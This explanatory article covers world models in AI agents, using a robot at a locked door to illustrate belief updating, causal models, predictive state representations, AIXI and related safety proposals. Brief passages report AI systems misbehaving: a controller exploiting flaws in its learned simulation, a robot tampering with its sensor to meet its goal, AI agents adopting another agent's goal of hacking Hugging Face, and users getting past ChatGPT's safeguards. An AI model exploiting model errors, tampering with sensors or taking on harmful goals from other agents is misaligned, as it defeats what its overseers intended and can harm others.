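# World Models in Agents: What the Concept Means and Why Agent Foundations Research Relies on It

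## What a world model is

In artificial intelligence, a world model is an approximation of how an agent's surroundings behave, accurate enough to predict the results of the agent's actions. A chess player who thinks "if I take that pawn, I lose the bishop" is using one. The idea has roots in psychology and control engineering, and is now central to robotics and to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are, ask whether anything that pursues goals competently must have a world model, and what that model would look like.

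### Agents and environments

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes, such as a robot, a game-playing program or an animal. Its environment is everything outside it that its actions affect and its observations come from. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*, which includes every fact that affects what happens next. The agent receives an observation *o* and takes an action *a*, and the environment moves to a new state. The transition function, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), gives the probability of each next state *s*′, given the current state and the action. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action, based on its history (the observations and actions so far) and, where relevant, the goal it was given.

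An environment is fully observed if the agent's observation contains the whole state. If part of the state is hidden, like the other players' cards in poker, two different states can look the same to the agent. Zhu (2026) starts from this second setting, formally called a partially observable Markov decision process, in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Zhu also points out that history can help even an agent that observes the full state, because past transitions are evidence about which environment it is in.

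### A robot at a door

Take a robot facing a door that is locked with probability 0.3. The robot has a lock sensor that is right 80% of the time, and the sensor reads "locked". How confident should the robot be? A locked door produces that reading with probability 0.8, an unlocked one with probability 0.2, so by Bayes' rule

$$P(\text{locked}\mid\text{reads "locked"})=\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.2\times 0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.38}\approx 0.63.$$

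The sensor is right four times out of five, but after one "locked" reading, the robot's probability that the door is locked is only 63%. Unlocked doors are more common than locked ones, so over a third of all "locked" readings come from unlocked doors. A second, independent "locked" reading would raise the probability to 87%.

The pair of numbers (0.63 locked, 0.37 unlocked) is the robot's belief state, its probability distribution over hidden states given its history. Zhu gives the general recipe for keeping a belief state current, which has a prediction step and an update step. Writing *h* for the history,

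$$P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)=\sum_{s_t}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,P(s_t\mid h_t)$$

$$P(s_{t+1}\mid h_{t+1})\;\propto\;P(o_{t+1}\mid s_{t+1})\,P(s_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)$$

The top line applies the transition function to the old belief. If the robot waits a minute, and a caretaker locks any unlocked door with probability 0.1 in that time, the belief that the door is locked rises from 0.63 to 0.67 without a new reading. The bottom line then reweights each state by how likely the new observation is in that state. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls this procedure filtering. Prediction without sensing is called dead reckoning, and it becomes inaccurate as small errors add up, for example when a wheel slips a little on every turn.

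The robot still cannot choose between pushing the door and fetching a key, because nothing so far describes what those actions do. Suppose it has time for one attempt. Pushing works only if the door is unlocked, while the key works either way. Getting through at once is worth 10, getting through after fetching the key is worth 6, and failing is worth 0. The robot now believes with probability 0.63 that the door is locked, so pushing is worth 10 × 0.37 = 3.7 on average, and it should fetch the key. Before the reading, that probability was 0.3, so pushing was worth 7 and was the better choice. Fetching the key is better whenever the probability is above 0.4.

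Now suppose the robot has the same belief but a wrong transition function, in which a push forces a locked door open half the time. Pushing appears to be worth about 6.8, so the robot pushes, although pushing is still really worth 3.7. The robot's belief about the lock is no less accurate than before, and the mistake is in its prediction of what a push does.

Some errors are harmless, though. A robot that assumed its sensor was 70% reliable would arrive at a belief of 0.5 and still fetch the key. How good a model has to be depends on the decision. The same textbook makes the general point that there is usually no best model of the world independent of what the agent will do with it.

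### Three things that go by the name

The term "world model" has no agreed definition. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists the competing usages and adds its own definition, and Zhu calls the term "surprisingly ambiguous". Most of the ambiguity comes from three uses.

In reinforcement learning a world model is a predictor of what actions lead to. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give a precise version for fully observed environments. For them a world model is any approximation $\hat P$ of the transition function whose error has a bound:

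$$\left|\hat P(s'\mid s,a)-P(s'\mid s,a)\right|\le\epsilon.$$

A world model's prediction error has to be measured against the environment itself. Zhu describes a network that predicts its own internal code for the next moment but has learned to give every situation the same code, so its predictions are always right and contain no information.

"World model" can also mean a representation of the current state alone. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks often train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen quantity out of a network's activations. If the probe can recover the position on a game board, for example, they may report that the network has a world model. Richens and colleagues distinguish their definition from this usage. In the door example, a probe might find the number 0.63 inside the robot. That would be a real discovery, but the robot that wrongly predicts the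 effect of pushing would pass the same test. As Zhu puts it, a learned representation does not by itself specify how the environment evolves.

Finally, "world model" can refer to a generator of video or simulated scenes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* describes a scheme by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li that separates renderers, which produce images, from simulators, which track how states change, and planners, which pick actions. It classes Sora, OpenAI's video generator, as a renderer. Another survey, *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), requires a world model to do more than produce plausible future images. A third, *World Models* (2026), objects that a video generator can be called a world model because it scores well on visual quality, even if it makes no predictions conditioned on actions, while a small model that supports good planning may seem too modest to qualify.

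Why does conditioning on actions matter so much? A model trained on video alone predicts the next observation from earlier ones, and Zhu notes that such a model averages over whatever the people in the footage tended to do:

$$P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t)=\sum_{a}P(a\mid h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a).$$

If nine out of ten people in footage of locked doors are carrying the key, a perfect video predictor will give the door a 90% chance of opening. That prediction is correct for the footage but useless to a robot that has no key and needs to predict what a push would do. Video models can still predict the results of actions, at least visual ones. For example, Genie 3, from Google DeepMind, generates its scenes frame by frame in response to the user's commands.

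From here on, "world model" means an approximation of how the environment behaves that can be used to predict the results of actions. Zhu defines the term more broadly, to include any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions, because knowledge from passive video can transfer to action-conditioned models and reduce the amount of action-labelled data they need. But agent foundations research is about how agents choose, and there the broad definition makes it easy to mistake evidence for one sense of the term for evidence for another. For example, finding a board position represented inside a network does not establish that the network can work out what a move would do, and a realistic video of a robot arm does not establish that the model that generated it could control one.

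### Explicit and implicit models

An explicit world model is a separate component of the agent that an engineer can query directly for predictions. An implicit world model is predictive information that someone could recover from the agent's behaviour or internals, although nobody built a component to hold it.

Reinforcement learning makes a related distinction between model-based and model-free agents. A model-based agent learns or receives a predictive model and uses it to plan or to improve its policy. A model-free agent learns its policy, or estimates of how much reward to expect, directly from experience. It has no explicit world model, but it may still have an implicit one.

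The door robot shows how an implicit model could arise. If trained by reward alone, it might learn to fetch the key after a "locked" reading and push the door after an "unlocked" one. An observer who knows the payoffs and trusts that the robot chooses well can infer only that the chance of a locked door is at least 0.4 after a "locked" reading and at most 0.4 after an "unlocked" one. Suppose instead that the robot still chooses well whatever the penalty for the detour to get the key. The observer can then vary the penalty until the robot switches from fetching to pushing, and calculate the exact probability from the switching point. The policy therefore contains that probability, even though nobody programmed it in. Richens and colleagues proved a far more general result of this kind, that the policy of an agent competent at enough multi-step goals determines an approximate transition function.

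Language models are the most debated case. They are trained to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Zhu observes that if the text alternates between observations and actions, predicting the action tokens amounts to learning a policy and predicting the observation tokens amounts to learning a world model, with one network and one objective. Ordinary text also describes many actions and their consequences. However, Zhu adds that predicting plausible sequences does not guarantee accurate predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions.

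Having a world model is also different from planning with it. Zhu cites Fast-WAM, a robot-control system that learns to predict future video during training but skips this step when it acts. It performs about as well as systems that generate future video and actions together. Learning to predict video may have helped by shaping what the network learned.

### From Craik to Ha and Schmidhuber

Accounts of world models usually start with *The Nature of Explanation*, in which the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) proposed that thought works by translating outside events into symbols, deriving further symbols from them, and translating the results back into expectations or acts. By a model, Craik meant a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. His example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines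 oscillations in the way the tides do. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives in its head and react to situations before they arise. Because it includes possible actions, Craik's model is close to the modern reinforcement learning sense of the term. Craik argued for models largely on the grounds that testing a bridge in thought avoids the expense of building it and sending a train across.

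Around 1990 several groups turned this into programs that learn. Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1990 report *Making the World Differentiable* paired a controller with a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, and trained the network to predict the environment. *pole-balance-non-markov*, a page from a modern re-implementation project, describes a task from that work in which the controller has to balance a pole on a cart when it sees only positions and must infer the velocities. *Planning with an Adaptive World Model* (Thrun, Möller and Linden, 1990) trained a network on an unknown environment, then improved a proposed plan by gradient descent, adjusting it step by step through a chain of copies of that network.

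Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT, disagreed with this approach. Robots that relied on complete internal models had worked in bare, carefully lit rooms and did badly elsewhere. In 1991 Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, because a robot that keeps consulting its sensors doesn't need an internal copy. His argument is strongest where a robot can look and try things easily and with little risk. The robot at the door should ignore the 0.63 and push if a failed push does no harm, but Craik's argument about the bridge applies again if a failed push sets off an alarm. Richens and colleagues think the success of model-free agents largely supports Brooks, though they also cite growing evidence that some of those agents learn implicit world models.

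Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, revived the 1990 design with modern networks, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes their paper as an explicit homage to it. Their agent has an encoder that compresses each video frame, a recurrent network that predicts the next compressed frame given the action, and a very small controller. For a car-racing game, the controller had 867 parameters, while the other two parts had more than 4.7 million combined. With only the encoder's output, the agent scored 632 and wobbled on the bends. When the controller also received the predictor's internal state, the agent scored 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. It did not simulate possible futures while driving.

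Some of the 274 points may be due to memory rather than prediction. A single frame doesn't show how fast the car is moving, and the predictor's internal state also serves as a memory of earlier frames.

In a second experiment, Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller to dodge fireballs entirely inside the predictor's simulation, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game. The result depended on how random the dream was. When it was nearly deterministic, the controller survived for 2,086 time steps in the dream but only 193 in the game, slightly worse than acting at random (210), because the monsters in that dream never fired, whatever the controller did. With more randomness, the dream score fell to 918 and the game score rose to 1,092, above the 750 needed to solve the task. In early trials, the controller also learned to move in ways that kept the simulated monsters from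 firing during some runs, or that made fireballs vanish as they formed. So a learned model can replace the environment for training, but an agent that optimises against the model will find and exploit the model's mistakes.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Conceptual arguments, such as the one about the door, explain why a world model would be useful. They can't establish that every capable agent has one, since two memorised rules work just as well on a single fixed task. A theorem can prove that all agents meeting its assumptions have a world model, however they were built, so the assumptions deserve most of the scrutiny. For instance, the result by Richens and colleagues assumes a fully observed environment, which excludes a door with a hidden lock.

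In controlled experiments on trained networks, researchers can learn what a particular system relies on by removing a part, as Ha and Schmidhuber did with the predictor, or by altering an internal value and watching how the behaviour changes. They mostly do this in small environments where they know the true transition function. Language-model agents doing real tasks are much closer to the systems people care about, but researchers rarely have the true transition function to compare against. An agent that acts well may be drawing on a model of its situation or on its memory of similar text.

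## Why some agent foundations research starts from world models

Agent foundations researchers mostly write definitions and prove theorems meant to hold for any agent, whatever it is made of. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, reports never having felt the need for an experiment, because the agents that matter, ones powerful enough to be dangerous, don't exist yet and current models don't behave like them. A commenter on the essay objects that humans and current AI models are both agents to some degree, so a theory that explains nothing about either is unlikely to be right about their successors. This objection has become stronger since an incident in July 2026, described by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face, a goal that came from another AI agent.

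### The argument and its weak points

Researchers who start from world models argue that an agent needs a model to succeed robustly, meaning across many different situations, because it has to predict what its actions will do. They also argue that the agent's goals refer to things in that model, so anyone who wants to know what the agent is trying to achieve, or what it will do next, has to know the model.

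*World model*, a reference page by the research group Dovetail, starts from the idea that an agent needs prediction to succeed robustly. The word "robustly" matters because an agent can succeed in some environments without predicting anything. For example, an agent that always keeps to the left wall will get out of any maze without loops. Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, uses this example to explain why an agent must face a varied class of environments before its success is evidence of anything. Nobody has established how varied the class must be. An agent may also succeed because someone else did the predicting. A computer running a scripted attack can take over thousands of machines without any idea of what it is doing, because the programmer predicted what would work. The script stops working once somebody patches the flaw it exploits, whereas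 an agent with a model could look for another flaw.

The claim that prediction needs a model is nearly true by definition if implicit models count. It is much less obvious that the agent must contain an identifiable part that serves as the model. Alex Flint, commenting on a post by the researcher John Wentworth, describes an agent that starts with a rough plan and samples many candidate world models. The agent scores each model by how well it fits the evidence, adjusts the plan slightly to suit it, giving more weight to models with better scores, and repeats. Flint argues that this agent should eventually reach the same plan as one that first forms its beliefs and then plans. But its memory never contains its overall view of the world. It also needs more computation, and Flint would like to see a proof that the most efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate.

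An agent needs a world model to have goals about the world beyond its sensors. The door robot can't aim to get through the door unless something in the robot represents the door. Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, expects goals to contain pointers into the world model. The question of what those pointers refer to in reality is known as the pointers problem. A goal can also refer to raw input. For example, a robot could aim to make its lock sensor read "unlocked" without having any concept of a door, and it might achieve this by tampering with the sensor. But people usually want a machine to have goals about the world beyond its sensors.

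Levine gives an example of why an agent's world model matters even when its goal is harmless. A drone with the goal of delivering a pizza will leave it in traffic if the drone's map marks a highway as the destination. Knowing the model isn't enough on its own, because a drone carrying a bomb could use the same map. In familiar situations, a record of the agent's past behaviour may be enough to predict what it will do, so the case for examining the model is strongest when the agent is about to face something new.

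### Does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

In 2021 Wentworth proposed looking for what he called selection theorems, which describe the properties of agents that survive selection in some broad class of environments. The selection can be natural selection, machine-learning training or market competition. Coherence theorems are the best-known example. Roughly, if no other strategy does at least as well as the agent's in every possible world and better in some, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. *Some Existing Selection Theorems* also includes Wentworth's repaired version of an old theorem about regulators.

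Coherence theorems describe a system's choices but not the machinery that produces them. Wentworth wants a theorem about the machinery. It would show that if a system robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of outcomes, then it very probably has an internal world model and a search process. The search process takes in a goal and returns a plan, while the world model takes in observations and answers the search process's queries. Each must be largely separate from the rest of the system, with nearly all information entering or leaving it through these inputs and outputs.

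This is the agent-like structure problem, which Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces within the field to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Wentworth gives no credit for results that show only equivalent behaviour or that assume an environment without hidden state. The theorem by Richens and colleagues would fail on both counts, because it assumes full observation and recovers a model from the agent's choices without locating it inside the agent. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) also leave structure aside in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, and ask only how much information about the environment an optimal policy carries.

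Altair's version of the problem has an agent made of a world model, a planning module and a representation of values. Let *A*(π) be the degree to which a policy π has that structure, from 0 for none to 1 for an ideal agent. Suppose the policy has run for time *t*, falls short of ideal performance by *g*, and takes ℓ bits to write down. Altair would like a function *f* such that

$$A(\pi)\ge f(t,g,\ell).$$

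Setting *f* to zero everywhere satisfies this but is useless. The hope is to find an *f* that rises towards 1 as the test gets longer, the shortfall gets smaller and the program gets shorter, though the program must stay long enough to fit a real agent. With such a function, one could use a trained network's size, running time and score to calculate the minimum amount of agent structure it must have. In 2024, Altair considered the idea too loosely defined to count even as a conjecture.

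A disproof would also be useful. Dovetail points out that it would mean a system could perform reliably across many environments without having the internal structure of an agent, and such systems might be safer to build.

### The giant lookup table

The standard challenge is a giant lookup table that lists an action for every possible history. For any agent that runs for a limited time, some such table produces exactly the same actions. The table has no world model and does no searching, so behaviour alone can't show whether an agent has a world model. Whoever or whatever filled in the table may have needed a model to find the correct actions, but the table itself still doesn't contain one.

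So researchers add a limit on size. If the door robot takes 20 readings before it acts, there are about a million possible sequences, and a table needs a row for each. For 100 readings, the table needs more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows. A program that applies Bayes' rule is the same length in both cases.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025) makes this quantitative. If a program has answered *k* test inputs correctly, and all the inputs and outputs are different, a table would need 2*k* entries. Even with the best possible compression these take up at least

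$$2k\log_2(2k)\ \text{bits}.$$

A one-million-bit program that has passed about 31,400 such tests therefore cannot be a table. Repeated outputs compress better, so they weaken the bound.

Excluding the lookup table still leaves policies that predict nothing. If the robot's readings are independent and the payoffs stay as they were, the best policy is to fetch the key if "locked" readings outnumber "unlocked" ones, and otherwise push. This rule is tiny, and no part of it predicts anything. A commenter on *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes a similar complaint, that it matters much more which algorithm a program runs than whether it is a table. Altair's alternative filter, robustness, does better because it also excludes the counting rule, which fails if the robot has to handle new payoffs and less reliable sensors as well. Any table that lacks rows for these conditions fails too.

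A limit on training data works in a similar way, and raises the question of which environments select for world-modelling. Suppose an agent can store good actions for only a limited number of situations. In a new situation, it reuses the action stored for the most similar one, and the less similar the two are, the less likely the action is to work. In some environments, nearly every new situation will be too different from the stored ones for this to work, so training or evolution will favour agents that work out what situation they are in.

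That is a plausible account of where the pressure comes from, but it relies on a measure of similarity that nobody has. Physical similarity would not work, because shuffling the distant galaxies would change the universe enormously but make almost no difference to what an agent on Earth should do. The argument also supports search less than modelling, since an agent might get from a model to an action by a more direct calculation.

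*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) applies the challenge to language models. It holds that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Rarity should therefore reduce a language model's performance more than a person's, for example in chess with slightly changed rules. But unless the measure of similarity is fixed in advance, any surprising success can be attributed to something similar in the data. Lookup tables and world models may also be compatible. One commenter on *LLMs as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) suggests that a world model could be spread over many shallow circuits, each doing a small piece of the work.

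### Models that are wrong, and where they come from

A theorem that concludes an agent has a world model needs a definition of one. *World model* rejects the obvious mathematical candidate, an isomorphism (an exact one-to-one match between the structure of the model and the structure of the world), because no agent could hold a perfect copy of the world in its head. A homomorphism, which may merge details but must get everything it keeps exactly right, is usually too strict as well. Dovetail therefore expects any useful definition to have an error parameter. This could be a single number, like the ε of Richens and colleagues, but two models can be wrong in ways that can't be compared. For example, if one robot misjudges locks and another misjudges distances, neither has the better model overall. A partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of models and leaves others unranked, would describe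 such cases better.

Dovetail says much less about how an agent learns its model. Most AI theory is already about learning, and the group expects many of its results to need only the assumption that the agent has a reasonable model, however the agent got it. This saves a lot of work, but it could lead to useless theorems about models that no agent could learn. A real agent has to learn from limited data with limited computing, and *World model* acknowledges that this restricts what its model can be.

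### Two safety proposals that need an explicit model

Two proposals for safer AI put an explicit world model at the centre of the design. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes one of them. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this assurance, since testers may miss a serious failure. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

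The main objection is that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, is extremely sceptical that the approach will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

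Defenders reply that the model need not be accurate in every respect if it errs on the side of caution. Suppose a failed push at the door sets off an alarm with an unknown probability between 0.1 and 0.5. With a 0.63 chance that the door is locked, pushing carries a 6% to 32% risk of setting off the alarm. If the specification allows a risk of up to 10%, a verifier that assumes the best case approves the push, and one that covers the whole range rejects it. The cautious verifier doesn't need the true probability, but the range must contain it and someone must have thought to include the alarm in the model. The usual safeguard against omissions is to monitor the system as it runs and switch to a safe mode when observations stop matching the model, which helps if the mismatch is detected before the damage occurs.

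The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed the approach with a £59 million programme, which has since changed direction. The original plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely and that AI had advanced faster than expected. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised AI to general tools for modelling and verification. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned second round of work on physical systems. Narrowing the focus to software is sensible because a program's code gives the verifier an unusually exact model, but it leaves the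 hardest part of the original proposal, modelling the open world, largely untested.

The other proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would predict without pursuing goals of its own. One part, the world model, generates theories that explain the available data. Another part answers questions by weighing those theories, so its answers are less certain when the theories conflict. Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea.

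One worry is that a good enough predictor is already most of an agent, because anyone could ask it which action would best achieve some goal, carry out the answer and ask again. The proposal is to use the predictor as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another AI's action will cause harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. This is a real use for a system without goals, but it doesn't stop someone else from using a predictor to choose actions, and a guardrail with a poor world model will approve the wrong ones.

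### Starting from decisions instead

Other researchers in the field begin with how an agent should reason and choose. Some of their best results concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Levine describes a program called FairBot that reads its opponent's source code and cooperates if and only if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem Martin Löb proved, that if a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then the system can prove the statement. Here the system can prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, both programs will cooperate. "Both cooperate" is therefore provable, and both programs find the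 proof.

Each FairBot has a perfect description of the only thing in its environment, so a more accurate model would not help it. Its only difficulty is working out the consequences of what it already knows. Research on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, deals with the same problem for reasoners with limited computing time. Work that starts from world models tends to assume that an agent with a good model can get predictions out of it, but getting those predictions may be the hardest part for an agent facing other agents as complicated as itself.

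## How formal frameworks define a world model

Researchers in several fields have defined world models as different kinds of mathematical object. The robot at the locked door is simple enough to describe in each framework, which makes it easier to see what each model leaves out and what counts as an error.

We also assume that the lock's state never changes, the door swings shut after every attempt, and the robot can read its sensor any number of times. As before, the door is locked with probability 0.3, the sensor is right 80% of the time, and the first reading is "locked".

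### A transition function and an observation rule

The robot's original model belongs to a partially observable Markov decision process. Levine writes such a world model as a pair (*p*, *T*), where *T* is the agent's transition function and *p* describes which observations the agent expects from each hidden state. For the door, *T* specifies that a push opens an unlocked door and does nothing to a locked one, and *p* includes the sensor's 80% reliability. Together they assign a probability to every sequence of observations, given a sequence of actions.

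The robot's belief of 0.63 is not part of this model. In Levine's version, the pair (*p*, *T*) stays fixed and only the belief state changes as readings come in. A robot that is unsure of the model itself can treat the unknown part as another hidden fact. For example, if it doesn't know whether its sensor is good or bad, it can keep probabilities for the four combinations of lock state and sensor quality instead of just the two lock states. Goals are also outside the model. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the reward and the policy as separate from the model, though both use its predictions.

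An error is a wrong probability in *T* or *p*. It can be measured directly only if the agent's model and the environment have the same list of states. If the robot classifies doors as locked or unlocked, but real doors can also be jammed, there is no obvious way to quantify the error in its transition function.

Models with different states can still be equivalent. Suppose a second robot also tracks whether the lock is brass or steel, and the metal makes no difference to anything the robot will ever observe. Merging the brass and steel versions of each state leaves all its predictions unchanged. Computer scientists call this merging bisimulation. The states being merged must produce each observation with the same probability and, under each action, lead to each merged state with the same probability.

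### Predictions in place of hidden states

In 2001 Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed a kind of model without hidden states. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) gives a fuller theory and defines a test as a sequence of actions paired with a sequence of observations, such as "push, and it opens". The probability of a test is the chance of getting those observations if the agent carries out those actions. In a predictive state representation, the state is a list of probabilities for a few well-chosen tests, called core tests.

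The door needs two core tests, "push, and it opens" and "push, and it stays shut". Call their probabilities *u* and 1 − *u*. The chance that the next sensor reading is "locked" is then 0.2*u* + 0.8(1 − *u*), and after such a reading the new value of *u* is

$$u'=\frac{0.2\,u}{0.2\,u+0.8\,(1-u)}.$$

Before any reading, *u* is 0.7. One "locked" reading lowers it to 0.37, and a second lowers it to 0.13. These values equal one minus the earlier probabilities that the door is locked, 63% and then 87%, although nothing in this calculation refers to a lock.

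Singh and colleagues derive the method from an infinite table they call the system-dynamics matrix. It has a row for every possible history *h* and a column for every possible test *t*, and each entry is the probability *p*(*t* | *h*). For the door, every column is a weighted sum of the columns for the two core tests, so the matrix has rank 2. Singh and colleagues proved that a system whose matrix has rank *k* needs exactly *k* core tests when predictions are weighted sums of this kind.

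A model with hidden states needs at least *k* of them, and sometimes no finite number is enough. Herbert Jaeger found a system of rank 3 that no finite hidden-state model can reproduce. Predictive state representations can reproduce it because their weights, unlike the probabilities in a hidden-state model, can be negative. A model that remembers only the last few readings is weaker still, and fails even for the door, where an hour-old reading is as informative as the latest one.

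A predictive state representation doesn't explain its predictions. It gives the robot's push a 37% chance of succeeding without attributing the failures to a bolt. But its errors are easy to define. An error is a wrong probability for some test after some history, and anyone who can repeat the history and the test often enough can estimate the error without looking inside the door. Two models are equivalent if they give every test the same probability after every history. They needn't use the same core tests, because one set of probabilities can be converted into the other. A robot that stored the chance *r* of a "locked" reading instead of *u* could recover *u* from *r* = 0.8 − 0.6*u*. Finding a suitable set of tests and estimating the weights are separate problems, which *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) calls discovery and learning.

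### Causal models and Pearl's three levels

Suppose somebody tapes a card over the sensor's display so that it reads "locked" whether or not the door is locked. A real "locked" reading raised the probability of a locked door from 0.3 to 0.63, but the card should leave it at 0.3 because changing the display doesn't affect the lock. A model must represent what causes what to get this right.

A structural causal model, as *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) defines it, has an equation for each variable:

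$$V_j=f_j(PA_j,U_j).$$

Here *PA<sub>j</sub>* stands for the direct causes of *V<sub>j</sub>* among the model's variables, and *U<sub>j</sub>* stands for influences from outside the model. For example, the sensor reading depends on the lock and on sensor noise. An intervention replaces one equation with a chosen value and leaves the others unchanged, which is what the card does to the sensor.

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts questions about such a system into three levels:

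- **Association**, *P*(*y* | *x*), is about what seeing *x* implies for *y*. The answer for a real "locked" reading is 0.63.
- **Intervention**, *P*(*y* | do(*x*)), is about what happens to *y* if someone sets *x*. The answer for the card is 0.3.
- **Counterfactual**, *P*(*y<sub>x</sub>* | *x*′, *y*′), is about what *y* would have been under *x*, given that *x*′ and *y*′ actually happened.

Pearl's main point is that information from a lower level isn't enough to answer a question at a higher one. Suppose half of all visits to the door are in office hours, when it is locked 10% of the time, and half are after hours, when it is locked 50% of the time. Visitors know this, so 90% of them push in office hours and 10% push after hours, while the rest fetch the key. A robot that watches them will see 86% of pushes succeed. If it pushes regardless of the hour, it will succeed only 70% of the time.

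A robot that had also recorded the hour could have worked this out without touching the door:

$$P(\text{opens}\mid do(\text{push}))=\sum_{\text{hour}}P(\text{opens}\mid\text{push},\text{hour})\,P(\text{hour})=0.9\times0.5+0.5\times0.5=0.7.$$

The formula derives the effect of an action from observations by adding the causal assumption that nothing except the hour affects both the lock and what visitors choose. Pearl notes that in a case like this, the recorded data can't test that assumption.

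Pearl used the hierarchy to argue that the machine learning of 2018 worked almost entirely at the level of association. This never described reinforcement learning well, since an agent that tries actions and records the results is collecting interventional data. The transition function of a decision process is also interventional, if choosing an action amounts to setting it from outside. But it covers only the agent's own actions, so the robot can't use it to predict the effect of the card unless taping cards over displays is one of those actions.

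Counterfactuals need more than a transition function. A different door opens half the time when the robot pushes and half the time when it pulls, because a mechanism inside resets at random before each attempt. In one version of the door, the reset determines whether it opens by pushing or by pulling. In another, it determines whether the door is free or jammed. If the robot pushes and the door stays shut, a pull would certainly have worked in the first version and certainly failed in the second. Both versions have the same transition function, and the robot can't tell them apart through any series of attempts because it can't push and pull on the same attempt.

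Nayebi (2026) states in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that even an exact transition function does not generally determine what would have happened under a different action. Determining that requires a model that specifies how chance events carry over from one action to the other, such as a structural causal model. An agent can plan without this information, because planning concerns the effects of future actions, but it needs counterfactuals to work out whether a different choice would have avoided a past failure.

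*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) counts two causal models as consistent at a given level if they agree on every statement at that level, but agreement at one level doesn't guarantee agreement at the next. For the same reason, data from a lower level can't reveal some errors at a higher one. A model in which the display controls the lock can fit every recorded reading perfectly, yet it wrongly implies that the taped card raises the chance of a locked door to 63%.

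### AIXI's mixture of all computable environments

So far somebody has had to choose the states, tests or variables. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has no such list. Its world model is a weighted mixture of every environment that a computer program could produce. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\left[r_k+\cdots+r_m\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

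The world model is the last sum. *U* is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q* in bits. The sum includes every program that outputs exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r* when given the actions *a*. Each program has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, so one extra bit of length halves the weight. The rest of the formula describes planning. AIXI considers each action from the current cycle *k* to its last cycle *m*, averages over what it might observe, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. It learns by dropping programs whose output doesn't match what has happened so far.

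Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the same model as a mixture of environments ν with weights *w*(ν), where *e* stands for observations and rewards:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t}).$$

If the only candidate environments were one with a locked door and one with an unlocked door, and the locked one took one more bit to describe, AIXI would give the locked one a starting weight of 1/3, and a "locked" reading would raise it to 0.67. This is close to the robot's 0.63 only by coincidence, because the starting weights come from program length, not from how often doors are locked. If the locked environment took ten more bits to describe than the unlocked one, AIXI would need five "locked" readings in a row to reach even odds.

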